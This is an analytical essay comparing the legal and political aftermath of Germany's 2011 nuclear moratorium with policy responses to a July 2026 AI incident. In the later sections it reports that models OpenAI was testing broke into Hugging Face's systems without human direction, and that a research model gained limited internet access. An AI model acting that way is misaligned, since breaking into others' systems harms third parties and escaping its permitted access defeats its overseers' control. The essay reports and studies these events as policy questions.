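The moratorium failed in court, but its effects were permanent. The federal government had left the shutdown orders to the states, and on 18 March 2011 the environment ministry of Hesse ordered RWE, one of the four big power companies, to stop its two reactors at Biblis. RWE obeyed but sued, arguing that the reactors met every safety requirement and that the state therefore had no legal ground to close them (World Nuclear News, *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*).

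Hesse's highest administrative court ruled for RWE in February 2013, finding that the ministry had not given the company a proper hearing and had exceeded its discretion (Power Magazine, *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*). By January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court had rejected the state's appeal, calling the missing hearing a "substantial procedural error" (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). A hearing might have taken only days, but it would not have fixed the second fault. The ruling could not reopen Biblis, because parliament had closed it for good in August 2011. It only allowed RWE to seek damages, and the company claimed €235 million.

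In April 2011 EnBW, the owner of Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1, publicly doubted that the moratorium was legal but said it would not go to court. After RWE's victory, it demanded €261 million. A regional court in Bonn dismissed the claim in April 2016 because EnBW had not used every legal means to stop the damage when the order came, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016). E.ON, which wanted €380 million, had the same problem. The companies had good reasons not to sue a government in the week of a nuclear disaster, but they lost their claims by waiting.

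The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out law itself in its judgment of 6 December 2016. It held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the exit even without new evidence of danger at German plants, and that parliament could take back the extra allowances of 2010 without compensation. The state did owe some redress for two other losses. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use up all of their 2002 allowances in their own plants, and some companies had invested in their reactors between December 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension.

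Parliament tried to settle these debts with an amendment in 2018, and Vattenfall sued again. In September 2020 the Constitutional Court found that the amendment had never taken effect, because it depended on a clearance from the European Commission that had not come in the required form. The court also objected that companies first had to try to sell their allowances on terms they could not know in advance. In March 2021, ten years after the moratorium, the government and the four companies agreed on about €2.4 billion in taxpayer-funded compensation. Vattenfall received €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million, while EnBW and E.ON shared the rest. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case.

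### The debate in 2026

Chancellor Merz told business leaders in January 2026 that the exit had been "a serious strategic mistake" and had left Germany short of generating capacity, according to NEI Magazine. He said the government should at least have kept the last reactors running. In March, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used almost the same words about Europe as a whole. Brussels Signal's *Amnesia?* contrasted this with her position in 2011, when, as a minister under Merkel, she said Fukushima had severely shaken confidence in technology.

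Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister in Merz's own government, replied that nuclear power had already cost taxpayers billions and still needed state support after three-quarters of a century. Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister during the first phase-out, told Herrmann (2026, *Jürgen Trittin*) that the Merkel years, not renewable energy, were to blame for high electricity costs.

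Some supporters of the exit have conceded part of the critics' case. Patrick Graichen, a former state secretary in Habeck's economy ministry, said in November that keeping the last reactors would have provided more electricity at fairly low cost. He still thinks the exit was right because of the risk of accidents (Faktenfackel, *Apollo News*, 2026). In December, Habeck called Graichen's point obvious but doubted that keeping the reactors would have changed prices much. He declined to say whether the closure had been a mistake overall (Lada-Klein, *Robert Habeck*, 2026).

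Other countries once treated Germany as a model. *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes Spain's plan to close its reactors and quotes a clean-energy lobbyist who said in 2024 that Spain was following Europe's leading economy. Conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the Spanish election in late November 2026, though mostly for other reasons.

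Germany would find it hard to return to nuclear power. Merz's party supports it, but its coalition partner does not. A Bundestag majority for nuclear power would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which Merz refuses to work. In March, the AfD proposed restarting reactors, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. In November, an expert council at the think tank R21 also called for a larger role for nuclear power, Euronews reported in *Kernenergie* (2026).

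New reactors would not come soon either. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said that no private company could justify investing in small modular reactors, which are compact reactors meant for serial production in factories. Experts in the economy ministry reportedly share his doubts and think the design is not yet ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026).

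Restarting the old plants may be technically possible for a while. In June 2026, former plant managers urged Merz to restart them (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear campaign group. The study claims that up to 14 reactors could return to service, assuming dismantling stops in January 2027, and that investors would not need subsidies. The managers acknowledged that the plants' operators have no interest in running them again under current rules, but believe other investors would step in if the law allowed it.

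## Whether an AI incident could change policy in the same way

Writers on AI policy disagree about how governments would respond to a serious AI incident. Some expect it to make strict rules possible for the first time. Others think governments would overlook it or react to the wrong problem, and some fear a reaction so harsh that it would cripple a useful technology. An incident in July 2026 is an early test of these predictions.

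### The case for warning shots

Many specialists in AI governance count on a warning shot, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on the subject. They reason that the worst dangers of AI are too abstract for most politicians to take seriously until something concrete happens, and that visible harm would create enough urgency to overcome political resistance. Their best precedent is Chernobyl, after which governments took less than five months to negotiate two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

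On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had, without human direction, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Six days later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for a swift government response. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) argues that the harm was limited this time but that the harm from later failures of more capable models may not be.

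CNAS proposed that companies report serious incidents, including those involving models they use only internally, and that the government extend its existing oversight to these internal models. It also asked for more money for the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI, which has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. The German moratorium took reactors out of use, but none of these proposals would have done that to a model.

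### Why a shock can fail

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warns advocates not to build their plans around a future shock, partly because people may not trace the harm to AI in time. A cyberattack that relied on AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled group, and investigators may find out the truth only after public attention has moved on. By then, politicians would have tightened network security and left AI models alone. Leicht adds that near-misses rarely make national headlines.

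A shock can also draw attention to the wrong issue. AI developers try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first harm to reach the public may be a less important one, such as a faked video that causes a market panic. Leicht thinks this would matter for a long time, because politicians form their basic positions on AI during the first shock and will have taken sides and written laws by the next one.

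The Option Space tested the optimistic view against Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It found that shocks were more likely to produce international agreements when five conditions were already in place:

- an established institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
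- a technical or policy solution that governments can adopt quickly

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did no harm abroad and led to no treaty, although the American industry set up an inspection body that later served as an international model. According to the newsletter, the institutions for AI are weak, the causes of harm are hard to establish and the major powers are too competitive.

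These conditions apply to treaties, and national laws may require less. Internationally, Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan, but Germany passed its phase-out law even though the accident had not directly harmed the country.

### A race that disaster does not slow

A more formal argument comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy (the leader) pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other side (the follower) receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

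- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In Tan's model, each side deploys once leading has a higher payoff than following. A disaster would harm the follower even if it held back, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels when Tan sets them equal. Deployment therefore starts at V = I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D.

The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which, unlike the lower one, rises with D. Between the two thresholds, both sides race to deploy a system even though they expect a loss. Suppose that I is 10, π is 50% and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The race ends in deployment once V reaches 20, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment is worthwhile only above 120 if D is 100, and only above 1,020 if D is 1,000. A larger D therefore widens the range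 of V in which both sides race to deploy at an expected loss, without raising the value at which deployment starts.

Tan concludes that a warning shot would change little if it only convinced both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. It could even speed up the race, because a side that believes its own system is safer than its rival's would then have more to fear from letting the rival go first.

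The result changes if governments change the payoffs. A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 2D would delay deployment until it benefited both sides combined. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. Sharing the prize also raises the threshold, which grows without limit as S approaches one half. Monitoring the rival helps while it is far behind but could prompt a sprint near the end of the race. In this model, a warning shot matters only if it leads governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

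The pessimism depends on two assumptions. First, the follower's payoff assumes that the other side has already deployed, which rules out both sides waiting. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Second, Tan treats a warning shot as information about D. An incident might instead show that the systems are less safe than their developers believed, which lowers π. By Tan's formula, cutting π from 50% to 25% in the example raises the deployment threshold from 20 to 40. A shock that damaged confidence in a developer's safety work could therefore slow the race.

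### The fear of overreaction

Some advocates of AI development want to prevent an incident because of how governments might respond. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that one large disaster could turn the public against AI, as accidents turned it against nuclear power. It cites statistical work that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and it names Germany as a country that closed all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima and became more dependent on Russian fossil fuels.

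Three Mile Island supports this argument better than Germany does. The accident released very little radiation, yet it led to rules that made American reactors more expensive. The 72% figure is only an association and cannot show how much of the fall the accident caused. In Germany, nine of the 17 reactors ran for another four to twelve years, and the best-documented harm from the exit is a different one, deaths from coal smoke.

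The full commentary in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, recommends light oversight, a central system for reporting AI incidents and more expertise in government. CNAS recommended much the same after the July incident. People can therefore support these measures before a shock, whether they hope or fear that it will bring regulation.

### The response to the July 2026 incident

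State officials reacted before Congress did. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama opened an investigation on 24 August. By early November, Delaware had served the company with a subpoena, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

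These investigations support part of Leicht's warning. People traced the harm to AI within days, because OpenAI itself disclosed it. But the Alabama announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026), called the event a "massive" data breach. The stolen data was limited, and it was more worrying that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. A data-breach investigation can punish a company without addressing that problem.

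On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its own reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes this second pause to a separate incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

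The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 4 August it met leading AI companies to review a framework under which the government could examine models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that taking part was optional and that officials did not plan to publish the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework followed from an executive order issued in June, so it was not a new response to the incident.

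On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The July incident was only one cause of the accord. Others were the further incidents that companies had disclosed by then and growing local opposition to data centres.

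Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House by 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

In the Senate, the Democrat Mark Warner tried to pass a bill on the day of the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that under the bill, an AI Safety Board would have set enforceable standards, and developers would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block,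 and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said that the bill gave the board too much power, that federal standards must also deal with conflicting state laws, and that the United States was in a race with China. He was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with senators from both parties.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The table compares the official responses, counting from the day of the Fukushima accident and the day of OpenAI's disclosure.

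| Days after the event | Germany, from 11 March 2011 | United States, from 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Merkel announces the moratorium (day 3) | No new federal rules |
| 8–35 | Government appoints the Ethics Commission | Attorneys general demand records (day 13); companies agree to voluntary reviews (day 14) |
| 36–90 | Both commissions report (days 66 and 80); government presents its bill (day 87) | Voluntary accord; Cruz blocks Warner's bill (both day 70) |
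| 91–137 | Bundestag passes the phase-out (day 111) | Press reports Delaware's subpoena (day 104); still no federal law |

The German law took effect only on day 148, which corresponds to 16 December 2026. The bigger difference is that Germany began by shutting down reactors and held its review afterwards, while the American government left the models' developers to decide what to stop.

The July incident counts against the idea that a clearly documented warning is enough to produce binding rules within months. It is weak evidence about how a true disaster would affect policy, so it does not refute the fear of overreaction, which concerns far greater harm.

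### The June export-control order

The American government had acted much more forcefully a few weeks before the incident. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this and argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

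The July disclosure cannot have prompted the order, because the order came more than five weeks earlier. Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The timing suggests that officials were reacting to the release of a powerful product rather than to an accident, but it does not prove this.

The order resembles the German moratorium in method more closely than anything that followed the July incident. In both cases the executive used an existing law to take particular systems out of service immediately, without waiting for the legislature. However, Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, while the German reactors never restarted. If no accident lay behind the order, it is evidence only that a government can stop a model quickly, not that a shock would make it do so.

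### How the two cases differ

None of the works above compares Germany in 2011 with the United States in 2026 in detail, so the judgements below are inferences from the facts of each case.

Fukushima caused more visible harm than the July intrusion. It forced a mass evacuation, while the intrusion exposed some internal data and login credentials, which Hugging Face then revoked. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return early if a "catastrophic event" occurred before the November election. Even a supporter of regulation evidently did not consider the July incident catastrophic.

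Merkel could restore the 2002 phase-out law, but Congress had only drafts. On 25 June, a Republican had introduced a bill on mandatory incident reporting, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal from early June. Drafts leave the hardest disputes unresolved, including whether federal rules should override state ones. In Kingdon's terms, the United States had solutions available but had not agreed on which to choose.

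Germany's 17 reactors were at known sites and licensed by the states, whose ministries could order them to stop. The moratorium orders kept Biblis offline even though courts later found them unlawful. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, and the June order showed that the government has some control over their public products. It has less control over models that a company uses only internally, and one of the models in the July incident was unreleased. Models that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

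Coal plants, gas plants and imports could replace the German reactors' electricity, though with serious harm to public health. AI may be easier to pause in this respect, because halting the development of new models leaves the existing ones running, and users of a withdrawn model can often switch to an older one or a competitor's. The main losers would be investors. Leading American companies were projected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to CNAS, and Trump praised AI executives for the growth he expected their technology to produce. German power companies also had money at stake, but they had no comparable investment boom behind them.

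Rivals may gain if one country stops developing AI, whereas France gained no lasting power over Germany when German reactors closed. Germany also removed a real danger to itself, because a severe accident at a German plant would have done much of its damage at home. Tan's model describes the opposite situation, in which the winner takes nearly everything and holding back offers no protection. Cruz's appeal to the race with China rests on similar reasoning. That reasoning applies more to a moratorium on the most advanced models than to incident reporting or outside audits, which need not slow a developer much. An American government that wanted to copy Merkel's moratorium would therefore face an objection that she did not, unless it could persuade China to stop as well or came to believe that the models threatened the country that built them more than they helped it.
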